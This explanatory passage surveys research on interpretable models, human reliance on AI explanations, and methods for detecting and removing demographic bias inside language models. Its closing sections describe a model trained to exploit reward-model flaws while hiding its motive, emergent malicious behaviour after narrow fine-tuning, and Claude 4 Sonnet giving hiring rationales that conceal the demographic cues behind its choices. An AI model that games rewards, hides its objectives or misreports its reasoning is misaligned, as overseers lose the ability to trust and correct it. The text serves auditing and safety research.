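The CORELS algorithm found these rules in the Broward County data by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin reports that the list has similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The extra factors also create more chances for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of COMPAS forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error.

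Being short does not make the list fairer. CORELS learned it from arrest records, which reflect uneven policing, and it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. The advantage of a short list is that a defence lawyer can see this rule and object to it.

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate on tables of meaningful features, such as age or debt, although many developers assume they must be. When many different models fit the same data about equally well, she argues, at least one of them is probably simple. She cites a 2018 credit-scoring competition that told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Readable models turned out to perform just as well. This is good evidence for credit and reoffending scores, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple model exists for other problems. *The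 Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case, but only for high-stakes decisions. In online advertising or handwriting recognition, a mistake may not matter enough to justify the extra work of finding a simple model.

#### Images, text and trade secrets

Nobody can write a useful points table for pixels, so for images Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training images. It might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows it has stored. These comparisons determine the output, so they explain it faithfully. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. But the network also learns what counts as a resemblance, and a person may not see why it scores two patches as alike.

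Simple models are even harder to use with text. An employer could have a language model extract each applicant's years of experience and then apply a points table, but people still couldn't follow how the model did the extraction. No short list of rules could summarise a medical record or answer a benefit claimant's question. Rudin's argument therefore applies best to the older scoring models.

Commercial secrecy is a separate obstacle, since even a simple model can be kept secret. Judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it. Rudin suggests prohibiting black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least making sellers report how accurate a readable model would be. She accepts that a broad ban could discourage companies from useful work. Some defend secrecy because people might game a published model.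 Rudin replies that if a model is well designed, people have to become better risks to improve their scores, for example by paying off debt. That seems right for credit but less convincing for fraud detection, where a published list of warning signs could help fraudsters avoid them.

### Whether readers catch a model's mistakes

A researcher with weeks to study a model may find an error that a busy caseworker would miss. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested ordinary users in four experiments, in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

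The first experiment had 1,250 participants. One group had no model. The others all saw the same predictions, but their model had either two or eight features, with its weights either shown or hidden. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict. They also said they trusted their model slightly more than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights did, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they followed its predictions no more closely, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

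The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices reduced to a tenth of the originals, gave the same result.

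The later experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the weights got better at correcting its mistakes. When an on-screen note pointed out the unusual layout, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. Officials might also do better if they recorded their own view first. The participants weren't property experts, though, and the first two experiments paid them a flat $2.50, so professionals might have been more careful.

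### Explanations and joint accuracy

Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI systems in those studies were far more accurate than the people. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 87.0% right. With a gap that large, an explanation could have seemed helpful merely by persuading people to agree with the AI.

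In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this by choosing an AI about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, about 100 remained in each condition. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was text highlighted by LIME or by a researcher, and for logic questions it was a short written argument.

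On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw LIME's highlights. That one-point difference was not statistically significant, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. Highlights chosen by a researcher worked no better than LIME's.

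On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can nearly cancel out in the average. Suppose an AI is right 84% of the time, and explanations raise people's accuracy by 1 point in those cases but lower it by 5 points in the rest. The net gain is 0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5 = 0.04 points. On book reviews, however, explanations helped when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people found its mistakes there easy to spot.

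Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people reasons for the AI's second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. This made people agree with the AI less often in those cases, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Medical professionals have more at stake than people rating beer reviews for a few dollars. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

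The clinicians first assessed two patients without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six patients with an AI model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

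| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought such heatmaps were obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients didn't have.

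With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain wouldn't have made up for the harm.

Age is a protected attribute, so the experiment also tests whether explanations help people notice discrimination. The test is narrow because each clinician saw only three biased predictions and was diagnosing patients in an online survey. An auditor who compared the model's predictions for patients under and over 80 would probably have found the bias quickly without a heatmap.

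### The wider evidence

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

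Whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone mattered much more. In one set of experiments with the same design, people identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Adding a human reviewer is therefore a weak safeguard if the reviewer is bad at the task.

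The results varied widely. Explanations might help with some kinds of AI and hurt with others, but the researchers had too few studies to test this. The experiments also ended too early to show how people use the chatbots of 2025 and 2026, which can answer follow-up questions about their advice.

### Over-reliance and the cost of checking

**Over-reliance** means following a system's advice even when it is wrong. Explanations can encourage it by giving people reasons to agree. In one example, the explanation highlighted the positive opening of a beer review but not its negative ending, so someone who read only the highlights would have misjudged the review.

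Checking recommendations also takes time. Suppose a caseworker gets 200 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and needs ten minutes to check each one. Finding all 20 errors takes 2,000 minutes, or 100 minutes per error, and many caseworkers would rather trust the system. A chart of feature attributions doesn't shorten the work, because the caseworker still has to read the file to decide whether the recommendation is right. Similarly, a heatmap shows which parts of an X-ray influenced the model, but the clinician still has to interpret the X-ray.

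Some explanations make a recommendation quick to check. If the system recommends refusing childcare benefit because page 3 of the contract has no signature, the caseworker can look at page 3. If each check takes 30 seconds and one in ten finds an error, finding each error takes her five minutes on average. This works only for mistakes that the stated reason exposes. The signature may be missing, as the system said, and refusing the whole benefit because of it may still be wrong.

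### Developers, decision-makers and the people affected

The evidence that explanations and simpler models help is strongest for developers. Readable curves revealed the asthma problem, and LIME revealed that the classifier relied on message headers. Rudin describes researchers who found that a network for reading X-rays relied on the word "portable", which was printed on images from one type of machine. These are individual successes, and nobody counted how often developers looked and found nothing. But a developer can treat an explanation as a clue, test it on the data and retrain the model, so a partly wrong explanation can still be useful.

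Decision-makers have a harder job, because they must judge one case at a time and usually can't rerun the model. The experiments give them little reason to expect an explanation to reveal a mistake. Readable models may still help them combine a score with other facts. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge may not know this. If the score came from a points table, the judge could see that the seriousness of the charge wasn't included.

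People affected by a decision need to find out whether the facts about them are right and what they can do next. The experiments with apartments, reviews and X-rays measured the decision-maker's accuracy, so they don't show whether a defendant could spot a mistyped entry in his record or get anyone to correct it. With Rudin's rule list, he would need to check only his age, sex and number of prior offences.

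## Finding and removing demographic information inside language models

People can't read a language model the way a defendant can read Rudin's rule list, so researchers look for traces of an applicant's race or sex in the numbers the model computes while it processes a résumé. If the model is **open-weight**, meaning its developer has published the weights, researchers can also change those numbers while the model runs and see whether the decision changes.

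### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Google's Gemma-3-12B, for example, has 48 layers. At each layer the model has a list of numbers for every token, called an **activation**. A layer adds its own output to this list:

new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

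Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network then processes each token separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the running total to a highway that carries information through the model. The name at the top of a résumé can therefore influence the activation at the last token, where the model produces its answer.

A **probe** is a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as a person's race, from activations alone. For each group, it calculates a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and it then converts the sums into probabilities. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained probes on the activations of three open-weight models processing statements about Asian, Black, Latino and Native American people. The probes identified the right group about 75% of the time.

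A probe can succeed by relying on patterns specific to its training data. Hu and colleagues also trained probes on hospital notes that mentioned only a patient's language or country. For white patients, the probes' weights corresponded most closely to words such as "Russia" and "Moscow", because Russian was the most common language among the white patients in those notes.

Researchers can also find a direction by subtracting group averages. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Résumés with Black-associated names average (2, 4), and the same résumés with white-associated names average (0, 4). The difference is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length, 2, gives the direction u = (1, 0). For any activation v, the dot product v·u measures how far v lies along this direction, which here is its first number.

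**Steering** means changing activations while the model runs to change its output. A researcher can add a multiple of the group difference to push the model towards one group's average, or remove the difference so the groups look alike.

### Presence, effect and use

A successful probe shows that an activation contains information about a person's group, but the model may never act on it. Suppose a model approves a loan whenever

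q − max(0, g − 10) > 0

where q summarises the applicant's finances, and g averages 2 for Black-associated names and 0 for white-associated ones. A probe could guess the group from g. But g never gets near 10 in ordinary use, so it has no effect on any decision.

A researcher could still make g change the decision. If she injects ten times the group difference, g rises by 20, and the score of an applicant with q = 5 and g = 0 drops from 5 to −5, so the applicant is refused. Her experiment shows that the information can change the output, but not that the model discriminates.

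To find out whether a model normally uses demographic information, a researcher has to keep the activations within their ordinary range. She can run a matched-pair test, or remove the group difference from the activations and see whether a disparity disappears.

### Hiring decisions with realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found demographic information inside language models and removed it. They tested three groups of commercial models, which were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude models from Anthropic, where Marks works. They also tested the open-weight models Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3.

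The researchers used 111 real résumés from information technology workers. They changed the names and pronouns to signal a Black or white man or woman, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, which ranged from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. Most of the published figures are averages across the four instructions.

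With a bare prompt, the interview rates of Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Mistral's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. With the same details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

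Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When the commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, the gap vanished, but it came back when the prompt also limited them to accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Across all settings, average gaps reached 12 points, and the gaps for some individual combinations of model, prompt and anti-bias instruction reached 15.

Whenever the added context produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. The cause is still unclear. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was responsible, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it. They also found gaps in the same direction for a job in Texas at the software company Palantir.

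Other models can have a different bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on more than 24,000 matched pairs each and found that the direction of the bias had changed over time. Among OpenAI's models, the gap was 2.12 points in favour of white applicants in 2023, 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants in 2024, and undetectable in 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or neither sex. A model that shows no gap under one prompt may show one under another, so an employer would need to test the model with its own prompts.

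#### The reasons the models gave

Karvonen and Marks examined the models' reasoning in settings where the bias was statistically significant, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. They found no mention of race or gender, so a recruiter who read the reasoning would not have noticed the bias.

The researchers then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which can write out a longer chain of thought before it answers. In one setting, it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often than white and male ones. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

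In the published example, the model accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected it under the name Todd Baker. Both responses noted the long experience, engineering degree and military background. The response for Williams described the candidate's core skills as transferable to a technology company, while the response for Baker gave the lack of experience at a modern technology company as a reason for rejection. Either response would look sensible to someone who saw only that one.

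Race or gender may not have decided all 63 cases, because almost any change to the text can flip a borderline decision. But random flips should roughly cancel out between groups, so they wouldn't produce a 10-point gap.

### Editing out race and gender

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried removing the information from the activations of the four open-weight models. Their method has four steps:

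1. Run the model on short invented decision scenarios that signal different groups, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. Divide each number in the result by how much it normally varies, then scale the whole list to length 1 to get the direction u.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u.
4. While the model processes a résumé, replace every activation v with

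v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

In the two-number example, the groups average 2 and 0 along u = (1, 0), so the midpoint b is 1. If one candidate's activation is (3, 4), it is 2 above the midpoint along u, so the edit subtracts 2 × (1, 0) and leaves (1, 4). Another candidate's activation of (−1, 5) becomes (1, 5). Both candidates now have the same first number, while their second numbers, which might reflect their experience, haven't changed.

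Karvonen and Marks applied this edit for race and gender together, to every token at every layer. They moved activations to the midpoint because setting them to zero can take a model far outside its normal range. If the groups averaged 100 and 102 along u, for example, 101 would be a normal value but zero would not. In early trials, zeroing the activations along these directions worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

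After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The table shows two side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The last two columns give the share of all candidates that each model accepted under a realistic prompt.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
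| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Losses on the exam ranged from 0.1 to 3.7 points, and acceptance rates changed more. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that probably doesn't fully explain the change for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising white candidates to the level of Black candidates would lift the average acceptance rate by 6 points. Closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add another 6. The edit lifted the rate by 13.5 points, so it seems to have also made the model more lenient in general.

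#### When a college signals race

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse. The edit greatly reduced this gap too, although its directions came from scenarios that didn't involve colleges.

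A college can also indicate prestige or region, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race. The effect of the edit makes race a more likely explanation. This effect is also the main advantage of editing the model over deleting names, which leaves a candidate's college and other proxies in place.

#### What the edit leaves untouched

The experiment gives good evidence that these models normally use group information in hiring decisions, because the edit nearly eliminates the disparity while keeping activations close to their ordinary range. The evidence is imperfect because editing every layer may have changed other things, as Gemma-3 12B's leniency suggests.

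The study covers two races, two genders and one industry, and didn't test bias by age or disability. The prompts contained little about the job, and the researchers didn't test a full hiring process with recruiters and interviews. They also didn't measure whether the edited models chose better candidates. A high exam score is weak evidence that a model chooses better candidates, since the exam doesn't involve judging résumés.

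An edit like this also addresses only the gap between otherwise identical résumés with different demographic signals. If one group has had fewer chances to gain experience, an edited model can still select fewer people from that group. Removing information about race wouldn't have corrected the US hospital software either, because its bias came from predicting cost.

### Injecting a group difference into mortgage decisions

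A model can also treat matched applicants alike even though its activations differ by group. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) studied this using mortgage applications. The paper is a preliminary draft, and although both authors work at the Bank of England, the views in it are their own.

In one test, Gemma-3-12B had to approve or deny each loan application in 1,500 made-up pairs. The applications in a pair differed only in whether the name was more common among Black or white Americans. Each gave a credit score band, an income, a loan amount, a county and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. It gave different answers in only 22 pairs, 12 of which favoured the white-associated name and 10 the Black-associated one.

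The average difference between the two groups' activations grew from almost nothing at the start to a length of about 1,200 at the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 at the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying racial information and then suppressing it. But much of the growth probably reflects larger activations in general, because the difference was only about 1% of the size of a typical activation at both layer 24 and layer 46.

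#### Reversing decisions

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers injected it into the model:

h′ = h + α × μ

Here h is the activation at one layer, μ is the average difference between the groups at that layer, and α is the strength of the push, which ranged from 5 to 40. In the 100 pairs tested, the model had originally approved 32 applicants with white-associated names. Pushing the activations for these 32 towards the Black average at layers 18 to 24, with a strength of 40, turned almost all of the approvals into denials.

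Pushing applicants with Black-associated names towards the white average changed far fewer decisions, and the injections hardly ever turned a denial into an approval. In Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, decisions about applicants with Black-associated names were the easiest to change. Llama-3.1-8B became incoherent, assigning less than half of its probability to the two answers the prompt allowed combined.

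#### Whether the injections reflect normal use

The average effect of changing a name, which corresponds to an injection strength of 1, is about 1% of the size of a typical activation. Injections at strengths of 5 to 40 therefore amount to roughly 5% to 40% of that size. The matched pairs had already tested a strength of 1, and the approval rates were almost identical.

The results therefore show that the information is present and that a large enough injection can reverse a decision, but not that Gemma uses race when it decides ordinary applications like these. As in the invented loan model, a strong injection may push activations outside the range that real applicants would produce, and Llama's breakdown shows that this can happen.

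Tripathy and Buckmann ran two further tests to rule out that the decisions reversed merely because the injection disturbed the model. In a placebo test, they injected the difference between names from the same racial group, which reversed far fewer decisions. But this difference was much smaller, and they don't report scaling it up to match. In the other test, they took the group difference from layer 46 and injected it at layer 24, where it reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. But the difference from layer 46 is much longer, so injecting it at the same strength changes the model's activations more. Repeating both tests with injections of equal length would show more clearly whether the direction matters.

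Equal treatment in this test also doesn't guarantee equal treatment elsewhere. The mortgage prompt was short and plain, like the bare prompts in Karvonen and Marks's study. Gemma-3-12B was among the models that treated candidates almost equally under those bare prompts but showed a gap when the prompt described a real company.

Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators could require vendors to inject demographic differences into a model's activations as well as compare its outputs. This could help auditors find models that deserve further testing. But a pass mark would need a limit on the strength of the injection, based on how much activations vary between real applicants, because an extreme injection might change the decisions of almost any model.

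### Sparse autoencoders

Group averages give one direction for a whole concept, and that direction may mix race with other traits that names suggest, such as age or class. Looking at individual neurons doesn't solve this, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept.

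A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that tries to separate these combinations. It approximates an activation as a sum of features:

activation ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Each f is a fixed direction and each a is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training penalises poor approximations and the use of many features at once, so most strengths are zero for any one text. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name what the feature represents. They can remove a feature by setting its strength to zero while the model runs.

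This didn't work on the mortgage applications. Tripathy and Buckmann applied ready-made autoencoders to four layers of Gemma-3-12B and looked for features whose strength differed by race after adjusting for the financial details. The features that differed most had no recognisable connection with race. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it, with about 16,000 features each.

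Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, had more success with Gemma-2 models. They found features that responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to "incarceration". Steering with such a feature made the models write about Black patients and could also introduce these offensive associations. Attempts to reduce bias had mixed results, and the researchers think the method may be more useful for detecting that a clinical model relies on race. Their features responded to explicit racial terms, whereas the mortgage applications indicated race only through names, which may partly explain why the two studies had different results.

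Karvonen and Marks tried using autoencoder features to predict which models would become biased in realistic settings. They saw a suggestive correlation, but they had few models and many possible ways to do the analysis, so they drew no firm conclusion.

#### Removing features

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether removing features could reduce stereotypes without making a model worse at identifying which names are common in which groups. They asked Gemma-2-9B to match 400 names to races and genders, and to pick a race or gender for each of 41 professions. They measured bias by how far the answers about professions departed from an even split.

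Removing the 100 features per layer with the most influence on matching names to races reduced racial bias by 34.2% and name accuracy by 2.1%. The equivalent edit for gender reduced bias by only 6.1%, with slightly better name accuracy. These figures are averages, and the effect varied by occupation. After the race edit, answers about engineers and sheriffs were closer to an even split, but answers about janitors and carpenters were further from one.

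The same way of choosing features failed for education. Shan and Mueller asked the model what degree each profession requires and compared its answers with US labour statistics. Removing the most influential features increased the error by 75.5%, because the model started to answer "bachelor's degree" regardless of the job. Removing features that correlated with education levels instead reduced the error by about 31%.

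The study shows that removing features can reduce a stereotype while preserving most of the model's ability to recognise groups. Its task is further from deployed decisions than the hiring study's, since nobody should ask a model to assign a race to a sheriff. A more even split of answers may not make the model fairer to someone applying for the job.

### Editing single neurons

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, so some researchers edit neurons directly. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) compared activations on sentences that differed in one word, such as "man" and "woman", and switched off the neurons whose activations changed most. A small Llama model kept 99.49% of its general ability on average after they switched off at most 40 neurons.

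But measured bias sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The method selected neurons by the size of their reaction and ignored its direction. If one neuron raises women's scores by 3 points and another lowers them by 3, the two cancel out, and switching off only one creates a bias. In *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution*, Lin et al. (2026) instead traced biased outputs to specific neurons and changed their activations. They report less bias in three language models with overall performance preserved.

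Hu and colleagues tested neuron edits on the hospital notes. They asked each model to guess a patient's race from a sentence that mentioned only a language or country. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. They then pushed neurons associated with the wrong answer strongly in the opposite direction. This corrected all of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers, about 80% of Llama's and 75% of Mistral-7B's. A stronger push made 63% of Qwen's answers unusable.

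These correction rates are less impressive than they look. If a model's usual mistake is to answer "Asian", suppressing that answer will fix many of its mistakes, but it could also spoil correct answers about Asian patients. A fair test would include both the cases the model got wrong and the cases it got right.

The experiment also illustrates that a model doesn't necessarily use the neurons that are active. In Llama, neurons linked to Asian countries and languages were consistently active on these notes, but editing them changed the answers less than editing neurons linked to explicit words for Asian people, which were not consistently active. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network can compensate when someone edits neurons for indirect cues.

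### Whether an edit works on other prompts

An employer can't fit a new edit for every job advert, so an edit is useful only if it works on prompts its developers didn't anticipate. Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan (2025) on two much smaller models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Nguyen and Tan searched for a set of directions through which race influenced the models' decisions, then erased those directions instead of subtracting averages. This removed about half of the bias, but the edit transferred poorly to prompts with a different format.

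Karvonen and Marks deliberately took their directions from invented scenarios and tested them on real résumés, and the edit still worked for every company and level of selectivity they tried. The difference in results could come from the larger models, from editing every layer, or from the way they found the directions. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't identify the cause.

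The studies of features and neurons give more reason for caution. Shan and Mueller found that a method that reduced one kind of bias could increase another, and Hu and colleagues found that the relevant neurons varied between models. Karvonen and Marks tested only interview decisions on IT résumés, so their good results don't show that the same edit would work for loans or medical notes.

### Medicine and other legitimate uses

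Some tasks require the information that these edits remove. A doctor needs to know a patient's sex to interpret many symptoms, and ancestry can affect the chance of some inherited diseases, such as sickle cell disease. Shan and Mueller warn that removing too much demographic information could stop a model from recognising minority names in translation or search.

A developer can partly avoid this problem because the edits work while the model runs and don't have to change its weights. A company could switch the edits on for résumé screening and leave them off for other tasks. Karvonen and Marks designed their edits to neutralise race and gender in particular decisions, not to erase everything a model has learned about either.

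Switching doesn't help when one task includes both proper and improper uses. A clinical assistant should consider ancestry when it estimates the risk of sickle cell disease, but it should not associate a Black patient with prison. Ahsan and Wallace found features that responded both to words for Black people and to "incarceration", and removing such a feature could remove the useful information along with the stereotype. These edits could plausibly cause medical harm, but researchers still need to measure that risk. Hu and colleagues tested neither diagnosis nor treatment, and an average exam score could hide a serious mistake about a small group of patients.

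### Use in products

Karvonen and Marks name no product that uses their edit. The edit takes little computation, since it adds only a short calculation for each direction at every layer, but it requires access to the model's activations, which employers using GPT-4o or Claude over the internet don't have. The companies that make such models could use the edit, as could hiring firms that run an open-weight model themselves. They would have to calculate new directions each time they changed the model.

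Most employers can delete the name from a résumé more easily than they can edit a model's internals. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese-style résumés and found a preference for women in all five. Telling the models to ignore gender didn't reduce this preference in any of them, but removing the name eliminated almost all of it. Where a résumé contains few other clues to gender, deleting the name could work about as well as an internal edit, and an outsider could check that the name had been removed.

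Internal edits are harder to check from outside. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research that found vendors often can't support their claims to have reduced bias in hiring tools. A vendor could make the same kind of claim about an edit to activations, which its customers can't see. Customers could still run matched-pair tests on the finished product, using their own job adverts and instructions.

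## Inspecting large models before release and after incidents

Large language models can cause harm that no comparison between groups would reveal. They can deceive users or give dangerous advice. When they work as agents, running programs and using websites on their own, they can also do things nobody authorised. Developers look for these problems with probes, steering and sparse autoencoders, which researchers also use to find demographic information in models. Developers also read the reasoning that models write before answering.

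In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in one narrow field, such as health, and it began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Using a sparse autoencoder, they compared the model's activations before and after the training and found a feature that normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the feature made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the retrained model behave better. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely repaired the model.

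### Tracing a circuit

A single feature doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. In one test, they gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it completed the sentence with "Austin". The model could have memorised the link between the two cities, or it could have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

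Their method, circuit tracing, has four steps:

1. Train a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks that produces roughly the same output from features people can often name. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time.
2. Run the prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The result is a network of links called an attribution graph.
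3. Delete the weak links, then group and label related features by hand.
4. Change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the model seems to have used both reasoning and a shortcut.

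When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't explain that answer, so it is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

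Much of the computation remains unexplained even when the method works. The graph takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model drew information from one word rather than another. It also contains "error nodes", which represent the difference between the substitute and the real model and can't be interpreted. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* reports that without these corrections, the substitute for a smaller 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and estimate that even in those cases the method captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

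A graph can also predict the right answer through the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy network whose workings were known to test the kind of substitute that Anthropic uses. The substitute sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, and the usual training penalty for using many features encouraged this. In the Dallas example, a graph with this error might show only the shortcut and omit Texas. The evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary.

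Anthropic released its tools in May 2025, and researchers at several other organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the work. But the work is slow. Anthropic said in 2025 that a person needed several hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, while an agent's record can run to millions of words.

### An audit for a hidden objective

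A model's hidden objective is harder to find than an intermediate step in its answer to a geography question. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku such an objective and asked other researchers to find it.

The objective was to please reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained Haiku on invented documents describing 52 flaws in such systems, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these flaws and trained it not to reveal why it did so. The model also began to exploit flaws it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a set of habits.

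Four teams had up to three days to discover what was wrong with the model. The three with access to its weights and training data succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the problem, and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed.

With only four teams, the experiment can't show how much interpretability helped apart from access to the training data. The training documents described the flaws openly, so a team could find them with a good search. A developer whose model had accidentally learned an unwanted objective might have no such documents. The result is more worrying for outside auditors, who usually have the same access as the team that failed.

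### Inspection in the system cards of 2026

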